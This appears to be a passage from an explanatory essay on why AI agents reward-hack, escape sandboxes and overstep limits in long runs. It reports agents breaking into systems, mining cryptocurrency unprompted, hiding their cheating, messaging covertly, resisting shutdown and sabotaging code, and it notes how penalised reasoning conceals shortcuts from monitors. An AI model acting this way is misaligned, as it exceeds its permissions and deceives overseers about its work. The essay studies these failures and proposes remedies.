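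A capable model may instead learn to cheat only after honest methods have failed. Solvable tasks would then do little to discourage this, because the model seldom gets stuck on them. Even a small share of impossible tasks in training could teach the habit.

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) means that training reinforces rare behaviour slowly. The push is only 0.00006 if the model cheats on the impossible task in one run in 10,000, but 0.15 if it cheats in half of its runs. Cheating could therefore stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly. Training can't reinforce cheating that a model never tries, so a stronger model may be more likely to learn to cheat because it finds ways to do so that a weaker one misses.

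### Persistence and the price of stopping

The same arithmetic applies to persistence. If stopping always scores 0 and carrying on has even a 2% chance of scoring more, carrying on has the higher average score. The grader in the database example deducts no points for wasting time or annoying the owner, so training will favour another attempt if further attempts sometimes work.

Developers mostly want persistence, but it can go too far. When Anthropic employees tried out Claude Mythos Preview, their most common complaint about the final version was that it kept going when it hit obstacles that should have made it wait for a person. During training, the model sometimes retried a failed action hundreds of times, even though the evidence showed that the action could not succeed. In Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the AI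 safety group Palisade Research, attributes shutdown resistance in AI models to the kinds of reasoning that training rewarded on difficult problems. He guesses that OpenAI rarely gave its models tasks in which they also had to let someone switch them off.

Developers could change the incentive by rewarding a safe stop. Suppose the grader gives 0.7 to an agent that stops and accurately reports that it can't access the hotel's records. If every honest run on the impossible task ended this way, *r*_h would be 0.7 and the push on cheating would be 0.01 × 0.99 × (0.6 − 0.7), or about −0.001, so cheating would become rarer even though the task was still impossible.

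At first, though, few honest runs would end in a stop. If 10% do, *r*_h is only 0.07 and the push towards cheating is still about 0.005. But training also makes stopping more likely. By the same method, the push on the log-odds of stopping rather than continuing is 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.06. This is roughly 12 times the push towards cheating, because stopping starts out much more common. Once about 86% of honest runs end in a stop, the push on cheating turns negative.

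However, if a stop earned 0.7 on every task, the model would earn more by giving up on any solvable task where its chance of success was below 70%, including the hard tasks that developers most want it to attempt. An agent could also earn the reward by falsely reporting that a task was broken, which would be a new form of reward hacking. Developers can avoid both problems by breaking some tasks on purpose and rewarding a stop only on those. Catching more of the cheating also helps, because the reward for stopping can then be smaller. If the grader caught 90% of cheating, *r*_c would be 0.1 and a reward of 0.2 would be enough, so giving up would earn more only on tasks where the model's chance of success was below 20%.

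### What OpenAI found in its training records

After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI reviewed how it had trained the models involved. It searched the records of millions of training and testing runs, including the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site and make its "updated" time show a particular value. The site had no function for setting the time. The agent explored the machine, found it had far more control than anyone had intended, and used that control to change the time, for which it received a positive reward. In another task, the agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, although it could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs. The agent got past the barrier around the original and submitted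 an exact copy, and it again received a positive reward.

The first example closely resembles the impossible task in the calculation, because no permitted action could set the time. The task in the second may have been solvable, but solving it honestly was presumably much harder than copying.

OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training that contributed to the incident. Most of the cheating was simpler than in these examples. Agents would, for instance, find answers on public websites or in a project's version history. Over part of the training of the model that drove the break-in, agents also probed infrastructure outside their bounds more often. They did this especially often when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or faulty.

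Agents also learned to exchange messages through shared systems that weren't meant for messaging. The overall rate stayed fairly level, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the habit spread from training with an official collaboration tool, where working together earns reward. Models also sometimes tried to hide their cheating by erasing or altering their outputs. They discussed this openly in their chain of thought, and OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to fool human reviewers as well as the automatic graders.

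These findings are direct evidence that training rewarded forbidden methods, because OpenAI could match particular actions to the rewards that followed. The evidence that the rewards caused the rise is weaker, because models also become more capable during training, and a more capable model will find more ways around a barrier even if it is no more willing to use them. To separate these effects, OpenAI would need to train another copy of the model on the same tasks after fixing the flaws that rewarded cheating, but it reports no such comparison. OpenAI also notes that developers sometimes want an agent to find a hidden shortcut, so graders cannot simply penalise every unexpected method.

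The review also shows how impossible tasks get into training by accident. In May 2026, a task required an agent to complete a spreadsheet using online files that its sandbox prevented it from opening. After reasoning at length, the agent tried to reach the internet by compromising the service that supplied its software packages, but failed. OpenAI says it tries to repair such tasks, but that unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it hard to guarantee that every problem has an intended solution.

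Accidents of this kind are more likely in long tasks, which usually depend on more files and services. If each file or service has a 1% chance of being broken, independently of the others, about 5% of tasks that depend on five of them will be impossible, compared with nearly 40% of tasks that depend on 50. The real difference is probably smaller, because developers would notice and repair many of these tasks. Still, this is a reason to expect training on long tasks to reward more cheating, even though the reward formula has no term for length and a one-step task can reward cheating just as well. This effect doesn't require the model to have any lasting aim.

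### How often Claude Mythos Preview escaped its sandboxes

Anthropic published rates for similar behaviour in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's tests and risks. An automated system reviewed several hundred thousand runs from across much of the model's training. In about 0.05% of runs, the model tried to get around network restrictions and reach the internet, and in about 0.01% it succeeded. It used the connection to download data that gave it a shortcut on its task. In about 0.2% of runs, the system flagged the model for gaining more access within its environment than it was supposed to have. The AI safety researcher Tim Hua used the published rates to estimate how many times such behaviour happened.

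Hua (2026), in *Is Mythos good at cyber because it kept hacking Anthropic's sandboxes*, extrapolates from three pieces of public data to estimate a total of roughly 100 million training runs. At a rate of 0.01%, the model would have escaped its sandbox to download data in about 10,000 of them. It would have gained extra access in about 200,000, which Hua rounds to the nearest power of ten, 100,000.

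The total number of runs is the weakest part of the estimate. Hua claims accuracy only to the nearest order of magnitude, and at the same 0.01% rate, 10 million runs would give 1,000 escapes. The automated reviewer may also have mislabelled some runs, though Hua doubts this changes the result by more than a factor of two. Sampling error is a smaller problem. In a sample of 300,000 runs, for example, that rate would give 30 escapes, and chance would seldom change that number by more than about 40%.

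It is also uncertain how many of the escapes earned a reward. Hua thinks they probably did, which is plausible because the downloaded data helped with the task. Some commenters asked whether Anthropic had discarded the affected updates. Hua guesses that it kept them, since it would probably have mentioned discarding them.

Another commenter objected to an earlier title that described the model as hacking Anthropic. As far as anyone knows, the model never ran code on the company's systems outside its sandbox. Hua changed the title but maintained that the model had broken barriers people built to contain it. The downloads are clearly reward hacking, but they are intrusions only if the sandbox's restrictions count as part of a system the model had no permission to enter.

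One commenter asked why the rate of attempts stayed so low if internet access is so useful. A possible reason is that only about one attempt in five worked. If failed attempts earned nothing, the average reward for trying was at most 0.2, which is less than honest work would earn on many solvable tasks. Anthropic may also have repaired flaws as it found them. Another commenter pointed out that a single rate for all of training hides any trend. A rising rate would support the idea that reward was strengthening the habit, while a flat or falling rate would suggest that repairs had kept up or that the reward had little effect.

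Hua is about 70% confident that all this practice made Mythos Preview better at breaking into systems. Several commenters thought its programming skill was enough to explain this ability. One argued that a reward could make a model quicker to use hacking methods it already knew without making it better at hacking. Eagerness to hack matters more than skill for explaining why agents overstep, and the evidence on it is mixed. In Anthropic's test of coding tasks that have no honest solution, Mythos Preview cheated less than the company's earlier models. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the system card, gives its rate as 37.5%, compared with 45% for Claude Opus 4.6. Instructions not to cheat lowered the rates to 20% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

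Other parts of training may therefore have outweighed whatever Mythos Preview learned from the escapes, or the earlier models may have had at least as many rewarded escapes. The behaviour Anthropic saw in everyday internal use does fit the calculation. The model most often tried to bypass restrictions when it lacked the access a task required, or when an outage or bug kept it from finishing.

### The ROME agent's unrequested mining

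In these cases the agents broke rules to complete a task. The behaviour of ROME, an agent that researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba trained for software work, is harder to explain this way. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the company's firewall flagged the training servers for trying to reach internal network resources and for sending traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred at times when the agent was using tools and executing code, and the developers found from the logs that the agent had started the flagged activity itself.

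In one case, the agent opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone get around the firewall. It also mined cryptocurrency with processors meant for training. The developers say that no one prompted the agent to do either and that its tasks didn't require it. They call the actions "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning with tools.

The reward calculation doesn't explain the mining well. If mining leaves the task score unchanged, *r*_c equals *r*_h, and updates on average make mining neither more nor less likely. Cryptocurrency would be an instrumental goal for an agent that could spend it on computing power, but the developers don't describe ROME doing that. The model might have picked up the idea from text about mining and tried it while exploring. An update strengthens every action in a successful run, including useless ones, so a few successful runs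 that happened to include mining could have reinforced it for a while.

Some people doubt that the agent was responsible. *The Side Effect*, a blog post by thesythesis.ai, describes a prediction market that gave a 45% chance that the agent was responsible, 22% that outside attackers were, 11% that an insider was mining cryptocurrency, and 22% that the researchers had invented or misread the results. These odds are opinions and add no evidence about what happened. The matching times and tool records count against an outside attacker, but they come from the developers' own reading of their logs. ROME is at most weak evidence that training produces a general drive for resources.

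### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

A model rewarded for cheating might learn a trick for one kind of task, or it might learn something broader about how to behave. Anthropic researchers tested this in a study published in November 2025. They started with a model that had learned only from text and used extra documents or its instructions to teach it about ways to cheat. They then used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, and the model learned to cheat, as expected.

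The model also began to misbehave in ways that the tasks had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious people, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers used it as a coding agent, it tried to sabotage work, including the code for the study. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. Further safety training with ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

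The researchers then changed the training prompt to tell the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This suggests that whether cheating leads to wider misbehaviour depends on what cheating means in context. Learning to cheat against its developers' wishes may make a model more like a character who breaks rules in general, which is less likely when cheating is permitted.

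The study shows that rewarding cheating can cause wider misbehaviour, because the researchers changed the training and observed the result. But they also taught the model how to cheat, so the effect may be larger or smaller in ordinary training. Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview's training found no clear case of deceptive or highly surprising actions that weren't roughly aimed at solving the task, and no sign of unexpected coherent goals. In that case, at least, the sandbox escapes did not visibly lead to the kind of hostility seen in the experiment.

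Other experiments have found that cheating spreads between more similar tasks. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports experiments that trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1-mini, on examples of cheating that caused minor harm. Successful cheating on tasks where it caused serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. When the training examples included no oversight, successful cheating that required evading oversight still rose from 23% to 50%. Cheating spread more in the larger model. All the tasks were artificial and had a similar structure, so the models did not have to apply what they learned to very different situations. They also learned from examples to imitate instead of rewards, so the experiment is evidence about how cheating spreads but not about how reinforcement learning produces it.

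Fixes for the spread may be less complete than they look. *Conditional misalignment*, a 2026 follow-up, concludes that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only when something in the context triggers it. Inoculation prompting could have this problem because the training prompt is part of the context. The model may learn to behave well in general, or it may learn to misbehave only when its instructions resemble the ones it saw in training. Its behavior would look the same in either case if it were tested without such instructions.

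Inoculation also doesn't stop the cheating. Giving a model permission to cheat doesn't change *r*_c or *r*_h, so the push toward cheating in the formula stays the same. Hua cites a related criticism by the AI researcher John Schulman, who said the technique had let models spend all of their reinforcement learning practising how to break out of sandboxes. Even if inoculation keeps a model from becoming broadly hostile, the model may still readily break through barriers to finish a task.

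### Testing the cause by changing the reward

If agents overstep because training rewarded cheating, changing what earns reward should change how often they do it, even when the tasks stay the same length. Anthropic's 2025 study is one such test for the wider misbehaviour, which did not develop when the researchers prevented the model from cheating during training.

Fixing flaws one at a time may not be enough for ordinary tasks. One commenter on Hua's post argued that developers will keep having to fix new ways to cheat unless they reward a model that cannot succeed for explaining that it has done its best. The calculation supports this argument, because no fix can raise the reward for honest work on an impossible task as long as stopping earns nothing.

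Researchers could run a controlled test of this explanation by training two copies of a model on the same mixture of working and deliberately broken tasks, and rewarding only one copy for accurately reporting that a task was broken. They would then give both copies new broken tasks with a forbidden way around the obstacle. If the explanation is right, the copy rewarded for reporting should take the forbidden way less often. They would also give both copies difficult but solvable tasks, to check whether that copy had simply learned to give up.

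The companies' published plans include parts of this remedy. OpenAI says it is adding reward models that look for unsafe behaviour throughout reinforcement learning, and training models to be more honest about what they did and where they may have failed. It also plans to set thresholds for intervening when misbehaviour appears during training. It hasn't published separate results for each measure, so GPT-6 Astra's restraint doesn't show which of them works.

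*Let It Flow* explains that ROME's developers instead planted temptations in otherwise normal tasks, such as a coding job where changing protected system files is the convenient option. They then produced example runs that avoided the trap, so that the model could learn to treat some obstacles as limits.

Developers could also penalise the cheating they detect, but this lowers *r*_c only for cheating that the monitor detects. Suppose detected cheating now gets a reward of 0.1 while undetected cheating still gets 1. Training will then discourage the detected kind and, on an impossible task, continue to strengthen the undetected kind. Commenters on Hua's post raised this problem when others suggested giving Mythos Preview a negative reward for each escape that Anthropic had found. Byrnes objects to training against lies for a similar reason.

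In October 2026, Google reported evidence of this from a small training experiment on a model that was not part of any product. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that tend to go with cheating rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the experiment, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

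If the 26% rise reflects the total number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. This estimate is approximate because the rise was measured using features associated with cheating, which don't count shortcuts directly. Google also ran a comparable experiment in which the penalty did not depend on the written reasoning. The model's mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in that experiment, so pressure on the reasoning probably caused the fall in mentions in the first one.

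Training can therefore change what a model writes about its shortcuts without making it take fewer. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use this result to illustrate why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Similar training would also affect a review like OpenAI's, which depended on models describing their cheating openly. The review could find fewer such descriptions each month while the actual cheating increased. In Google's experiment, though, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end of training, so reading its reasoning would have exposed most of them.

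## Why trouble becomes likelier over a long run

Even if every step carries the same small risk, misbehaviour becomes likelier as a run gets longer. To allow for a risk that changes, let *h*ₜ be the chance of misbehaviour at step *t*, assuming that nothing has gone wrong before. The chance of at least one incident in a run is then

1 − ∏(1 − *h*ₜ)

where ∏ means multiplying together the terms for every step. At a constant risk of 1 in 10,000, this comes to about 1% over 100 steps and 63% over 10,000.

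Now suppose a second agent's risk per step also starts at about 1 in 10,000 but climbs steadily, doubling by step 1,000 and reaching eleven times its starting value by step 10,000. Its total risk over 100 steps is still about 1%. Over 1,000 steps it is 14%, compared with just under 10% for the agent with constant risk, and over 10,000 steps it is 99.8%. A developer who tested both agents for 100 steps could not tell them apart, and would badly underestimate how often the second one misbehaves in its longest runs.

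The formula assumes that the run continues whatever happens, but real runs end when the agent finishes or gives up. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, allows for this. In his model, each attempt can end the run through approved completion, a safe stop or an action outside the agent's permitted scope, and otherwise the agent tries again. If the chances of these three endings are constant at *s*, *g* and *e*, the chance that an agent with unlimited attempts eventually oversteps is

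*e* / (*s* + *g* + *e*)

If *e* is 1 in 10,000 and the combined chance of finishing or stopping is 1 in 1,000, the total levels off at about 9%, however much time the agent has. But if the task is impossible and the agent never gives up, *s* and *g* are both zero and the total climbs towards 100%. So extra time is most dangerous on tasks that an agent can neither finish nor abandon. This fits OpenAI's finding that forbidden coordination between its agents clustered on tasks no model had ever solved.

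### Why late steps can look riskier than they are

Suppose researchers collect 900 runs on easy tasks and 100 on hard tasks. Each easy run lasts 100 steps with a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step, and each hard run lasts 1,000 steps with a risk of 1 in 1,000 per step. Over the first 100 steps, the average risk per step is about 1 in 5,000. After that, only the hard runs remain, so the average rises to 1 in 1,000. A chart of all the runs would show the risk rising fivefold, although no run became riskier.

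Counting only the first incident in each run can make risk appear to fall over time even when it is rising. The runs most prone to misbehaviour drop out of the count early, leaving the safer ones.

A similar problem has affected the debate about METR's time horizons. Toby Ord, a philosopher, first found that a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time fitted METR's data well, and later concluded that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that curves like METR's cannot establish that the risk falls. Tasks with different but constant risks can together produce the same curve, and so can tasks that each become riskier as they go on. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant risks, the usual fit gave a shape parameter of 0.53, which would normally be interpreted as falling risk because it is below 1.

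Zhao avoids this problem by testing models on the same steps in tasks of two lengths. Each task is a chain of simple sums in which every answer feeds into the next, and the 24-step version is exactly the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 of these chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs, but in only 573 of 800 long ones. Within the long runs, errors also built up faster in the second half, at least on some of the chains. A second model, from a different developer, showed both effects.

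These were arithmetic mistakes, so they aren't evidence about misbehaviour. Much of the drop in accuracy also came from longer prompts rather than from more steps. When Zhao tested the two separately on Qwen, longer lists of numbers in the prompt lowered accuracy by about 11.5 percentage points, while asking for more steps lowered it by only about one. On the second model, the longer lists accounted for about half of the drop.

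### SpecBench and the size of the program

Two benchmarks published in 2026 measure cheating on very long programming tasks. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small program that reads data files to the core of an operating system. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. Hidden tests then check the same features in combination. In a database, for example, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test may require both in one query. The specification already demands everything in the hidden tests, so a program that properly meets it should pass both sets. The reward hacking gap is

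Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between their pass rates on visible and hidden tests widened with the size of the program, measured by the number of lines in a reference solution. The largest gap was 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs above 25,000. At the 90th percentile, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so the gap also varied among programs of similar size.

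More capable models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores. This is only weak evidence that they are more honest, because better programmers also make fewer of the mistakes that caused most of the gaps. Deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, an agent built each feature separately and the features failed when used together. One database passed all of its visible tests but only 35% of its hidden ones, and Zhao and colleagues say that the agent was not deliberately cheating.

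The most blatant exploit came from an agent that was supposed to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The agent instead wrote a program that stored the expected answers to the visible tests, which scored 97% on those tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, it had written a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. The result was partly due to the search program around the agent, which chose the fake compiler because it selected programs by their scores on the visible tests.

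The number of visible tests hardly changed with program size. The smallest tasks averaged 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, and the largest averaged 45,600 lines and 54 visible tests. Larger programs therefore had far fewer visible tests per line, which could widen the gap even if agents behaved the same way in short and long runs.

SpecBench compares compilers written by unsupervised agents with one that Claude Opus 4.6 had separately written under continuous human supervision. The supervised compiler's gap was 14.5 points, compared with a median of 55 for the unsupervised agents. But developers had checked the supervised compiler against more than 900 test programs, while the unsupervised agents had 46 visible tests, so better testing may explain much of the difference.

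In an earlier study by the same team, agents spent 100 steps trying to make small programs run faster. The researchers counted a task as reward hacking if the agent's program did better on a public speed test but did not improve in realistic use. The share of such tasks rose from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100, and the team concluded that hacking "compounds with optimization depth".

A growing total doesn't show that each further step is riskier. A constant risk that produced 26.4% in ten steps would produce about 95% in 100. If each task counts once, when it first becomes a hack, the risk was about 3% per step over the first ten steps and about 0.6% per step over the next 90. The risk for a given task may not have fallen, though, if the tasks that were easiest to exploit were hacked first. A later honest improvement could also remove a task from the count.

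### SWE-Marathon and attempts to cheat

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 combinations of model and harness on 20 tasks that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, including rewriting a large system in another programming language and building a working chat service. Agents had two to ten hours, and the median run took 2,347 steps.

The researchers reviewed all 1,300 runs with the help of an AI judge. In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one action that looked like an attempt to cheat, and in 10.2% it submitted work containing a deliberate bypass of the grader. Attempts occurred on 15 of the 20 tasks. The benchmark's defences caught all 132 bypasses, so none earned any reward. The true rates could be higher, because the review would have missed any cheating that left no trace.

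If attempts occurred at a constant rate, an attempt in 13.8% of 2,347-step runs would mean a risk of roughly 1 in 16,000 per step. A typical run on SWE-bench, an older set of shorter programming tasks, takes 187 steps, so about 1% of those runs would contain an attempt. The researchers did not run the same agents on short versions of their own tasks, so their results don't establish whether the risk per step is the same in short and long runs.

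Long runs can't be the whole explanation, because models facing the same tasks and time limits behaved very differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of its runs, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 0.5%.

Desai and colleagues identify when the cheating emerged in three runs: after about 25 steps, at about step 513 and at step 1,505. In the earliest case, the agent had decided it could not do the task honestly. Three selected examples can't establish a trend, but the first shows that an agent can turn to cheating without first working for hours. Attempted exploits also used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task, so simply comparing the lengths of honest and dishonest runs could make long runs look safer.

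SpecBench varies the size of the program, while SWE-Marathon counts attempts in runs that are all long and unsupervised. Both show that agents cheat or cut corners on long tasks. But neither benchmark varies how long an agent works without supervision, so they don't show that an additional unsupervised hour makes the next step more dangerous.

### How instructions lose their hold

The model's weights don't change during a run, so if it becomes more likely to misbehave, the cause has to be in the text it reads at each step or in the state of the task.

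One possible reason is that the original instructions lose influence as the text around them grows. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on managing an agent's context, cites work in which accuracy fell by 13.9% to 85% as the context grew, even though all the relevant information was still there. Researchers call this "context rot". *Governance Decay* (2026) describes a study by Gamage in which instructions not to do something weakened as a conversation went on. Gamage attributes this to the model's attention being spread over more text.

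Summarising the record of a run, which developers call compaction, can remove an instruction completely, because the summary replaces the original text. Suppose the owner of the booking website told the agent on Friday to use only the access it already had. If Saturday's summary lists the files moved and the errors fixed but leaves out that rule, then when the login is rejected on Sunday, the agent will see no sign that it was ever given the rule.

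*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tests five compaction methods with four leading models on three sets of long tasks. Compaction kept information that the agent could reread in its files, but dropped some rules that it could not reread. No method consistently scored better than letting the model write its own summary, even when the harness also saved the full history to a file. A benchmark that scores only the finished work can easily miss a dropped rule, because an agent may do the task just as well without it.

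A summary can also make a guess look like a fact. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveys 29 prompts that popular agent systems use for compaction and finds that most ask the model for decisions and next steps. The model may write down a plan nobody has approved, and after compaction the agent can't distinguish it from something it has established. In the database example, "get the remaining records from the hotel's server" could start as an idea and, after compaction, seem to be part of the task.

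These losses can accumulate. If each summary has a 95% chance of preserving a rule, and a lost rule never returns, the rule has only a 36% chance of surviving 20 summaries. If an agent has one constant risk of overstepping while it has the rule and a higher constant risk after losing it, the average risk per step across many runs would rise as more agents lose the rule. The increase would depend on the number of summaries as well as the number of steps.

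The strongest figures come from the Missing Boundary study, which Bouke describes. It varied whether an agent's constraints had degraded and whether the agent had an opportunity to act outside them. When both were true, agents overstepped in 55% of runs. In ten further high-risk settings, the rate was 62%, and restoring the original limit reduced it to zero, even though the agents could still take the forbidden actions. When compaction left out the limits on what the agent was authorised to do, the rate was 87%.

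Restoring the limit changed only what the agent had been told, so the experiment is good evidence that losing an instruction can cause an agent to overstep. It doesn't show how often ordinary summaries omit instructions, because the researchers arranged the loss. A fairly simple remedy is for the harness to copy the rules word for word into the context after every summary. This would not help with agents that break a rule while still mentioning it in their reasoning.

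### Goal drift over 100,000 tokens

An agent can also drift from its instructions while it still has them in full. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested this by putting agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions gave each agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received emails and news articles that favoured a competing goal, such as profit, but none contained a direct instruction to change goals.

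The researchers measured what share of its budget the agent invested in line with its assigned goal, with and without pressure. The drift score was the drop in that share under pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% gave a score of 0.2, out of a maximum of 1.

When the instructions simply told the agent to maximise profits, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 across the four models, and the two more capable ones, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. All four drifted much less when the instructions stated the goal more firmly, by adding that it was the agent's "one and only goal".

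A harder version tested whether agents could return to a goal after setting it aside. The instructions told the agent to pursue profit first, as a means to its real goal of reducing emissions, and then to return to that goal. The researchers varied the length of the first phase from two to 64 quarters and measured drift over the next ten. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in the shares it bought. But after the longest first phase, with added pressure, it often failed to sell shares it should have sold, and scored 0.72 on that measure. The other three models drifted more as the first phase grew longer, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 quarters.

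This is better evidence for the rising-risk claim than either programming benchmark, because the agents faced a similar test after histories of different lengths. Arike and colleagues then tried to find out which feature of the longer history mattered:

- They replaced the first phase with a single repeated token of the same total length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause.
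- They kept the agent's investments but erased its record of making them. Drift no longer increased with the length of the first phase, so the growing complexity of the portfolio was not the cause either.
- They replaced the agent's earlier responses with meaningless text. Drift increased with the number of these responses, and the models most prone to drift before tended to be the most affected. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant.

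The researchers favour pattern-matching as the explanation, meaning that an agent tends to keep doing what it has already done many times in its own record. The first two results are good evidence that the content of the history matters more than its length, but the third is only suggestive. If the researchers are right, long runs are risky mainly when the earlier steps have formed a habit that the agent later needs to break.

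By Sunday, the agent's record may contain dozens of errors that it worked around successfully, and the database's rejected login looks like one more. Soares's argument suggests that an agent willing to break in on Sunday would also have done so on Friday, but pattern-matching gives a reason why the same agent might have stopped on Friday and not on Sunday. This explanation extrapolates from the fund experiment, which tested whether agents return to an earlier goal and did not require them to break into anything.

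The four models are also old, and newer ones appear to drift less. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that most of the recent models in a similar trading simulation resisted the ordinary pressures. But when they took over a record in which a weaker agent had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction. This supports the idea that the content of the record affects whether an agent drifts, and it suggests a danger in systems where one agent hands unfinished work to another.

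### Breakdowns in long runs

Some agents lose track of the task without adopting a different goal. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 test by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, agents ran a simulated vending machine business over more than 20 million tokens. Every model had some runs that went wrong, with agents misreading delivery schedules, forgetting orders or falling into strange loops from which they rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection with when the context window filled up, which is evidence against the simple explanation that the agents ran out of memory.

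SWE-Marathon's agents also sometimes got stuck. One made the same tool request 877 times in a row. With Anthropic's Claude Code harness, the success rate fell from 41.9% in runs with the shortest streaks of repeated requests to 3.2% in those with the longest. With another harness, none of the 71 runs that used summaries passed, compared with 8.9% of runs without them. Difficult tasks probably produce more repetition and summaries, so neither comparison shows that repetition or summarising caused the failures. A stuck agent also does not necessarily break rules.

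However, continued work can also lead an agent to reverse a correct decision to stop. Bouke cites HopRefusalBench, a test in which agents search for information and should refuse to answer some of the questions. Further searching led models to reverse between 20.4% and 67.3% of their initially correct refusals, depending on the model. In the formula for overstepping, this lowers *g*, the chance of a safe stop, and gives the agent more steps in which to do something else.

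### Training a model to remember its instructions

In 2026, OpenAI paused internal use of a model it had designed to work alone for very long periods, after the model repeatedly took actions its users had not wanted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. OpenAI then trained the model to remember them better, and says the model "remained aligned through longer rollouts".

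This is the most direct evidence that forgetting causes misbehaviour in a powerful agent doing real work, because OpenAI tried to fix the memory problem and the behaviour improved. But the company gives no figures and doesn't describe a comparison model. Extra training on following instructions might have made the agent more careful at every step, which would make misbehaviour rarer in long runs even if the risk had never risen as a run went on. To show that memory was the reason, OpenAI would need to report a greater improvement late in a run than early on.

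Reminders may be less reliable than training. In their earlier study, Zhao and colleagues had agents check their own history for reward hacking whenever their public score improved. The hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on one set of tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on another. The agents still chose between solutions by public score, so the check didn't change what the search rewarded.

Better memory for instructions may also create a risk, because an agent that sticks to its goals will stick to bad ones too. *Inherited Goal Drift* points out that agents' inability to pursue a goal steadily currently limits some of the risks from deception.

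### An experiment that would separate the claims

The fund experiment supports the claim that risk rises during a run, at least for older models whose earlier work conflicts with their later instructions. The Missing Boundary study supports it for agents whose summaries omit a rule, and OpenAI's report suggests the same. SpecBench and SWE-Marathon are compatible with rising risk, but neither measures risk at different points in comparable runs, so they support at most the claim that longer runs give agents more chances to misbehave.

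Researchers could test this with the database move by randomly choosing whether the hotel's server rejects the agent's login at step 10 or step 1,000. The runs would otherwise be identical, and all would be long enough to reach step 1,000. Agents should try to break in equally often at both points if longer runs only give them more chances to misbehave, but more often at step 1,000 if the risk at each chance also rises. If agents attempted a break-in in 5% of runs at one point and 10% at the other, researchers would need about 435 runs for each point to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

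Three more versions of the late test would help to explain any rise:

- The harness repeats the original instructions just before the login fails. If the difference disappears, the agent had probably forgotten them or lost them in a summary.
- The agent starts with the instructions and the half-moved database, but no record of its earlier work. If the difference remains, it comes from the state of the task.
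- The earlier steps contain no errors to work around. If the difference disappears, the agent had probably learned from its own record to treat every obstacle as something to get past.

Researchers would also have to record more than they usually do. Bouke divides the risk of overstepping into the chance that an agent tries and the chance that its environment lets it succeed. If a study counts only successful intrusions, an agent that tries to break into a well-protected server and fails will look safe. Studies also need to record safe stops, in which an agent gives up and reports the problem, separately from runs that end because time ran out. Of the 102 evaluations that Bouke audited, only 26 released any of their step-by-step records, and none reported everything needed to estimate how all these risks change during a run.

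With those records, researchers could also study misbehaviour that arises without a planted temptation. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a suitable model for a different event, an agent's first decision to claim a reward:

log(*h*ₜ / (1 − *h*ₜ)) = αₜ + *X*β

Here αₜ is the effect of being at step *t*, and *X*β covers the effects of the model and the experimental conditions. If αₜ increases when the tasks and opportunities are comparable, the risk at each step is rising during a run. If it stays flat, the extra incidents in long runs come from having more steps.

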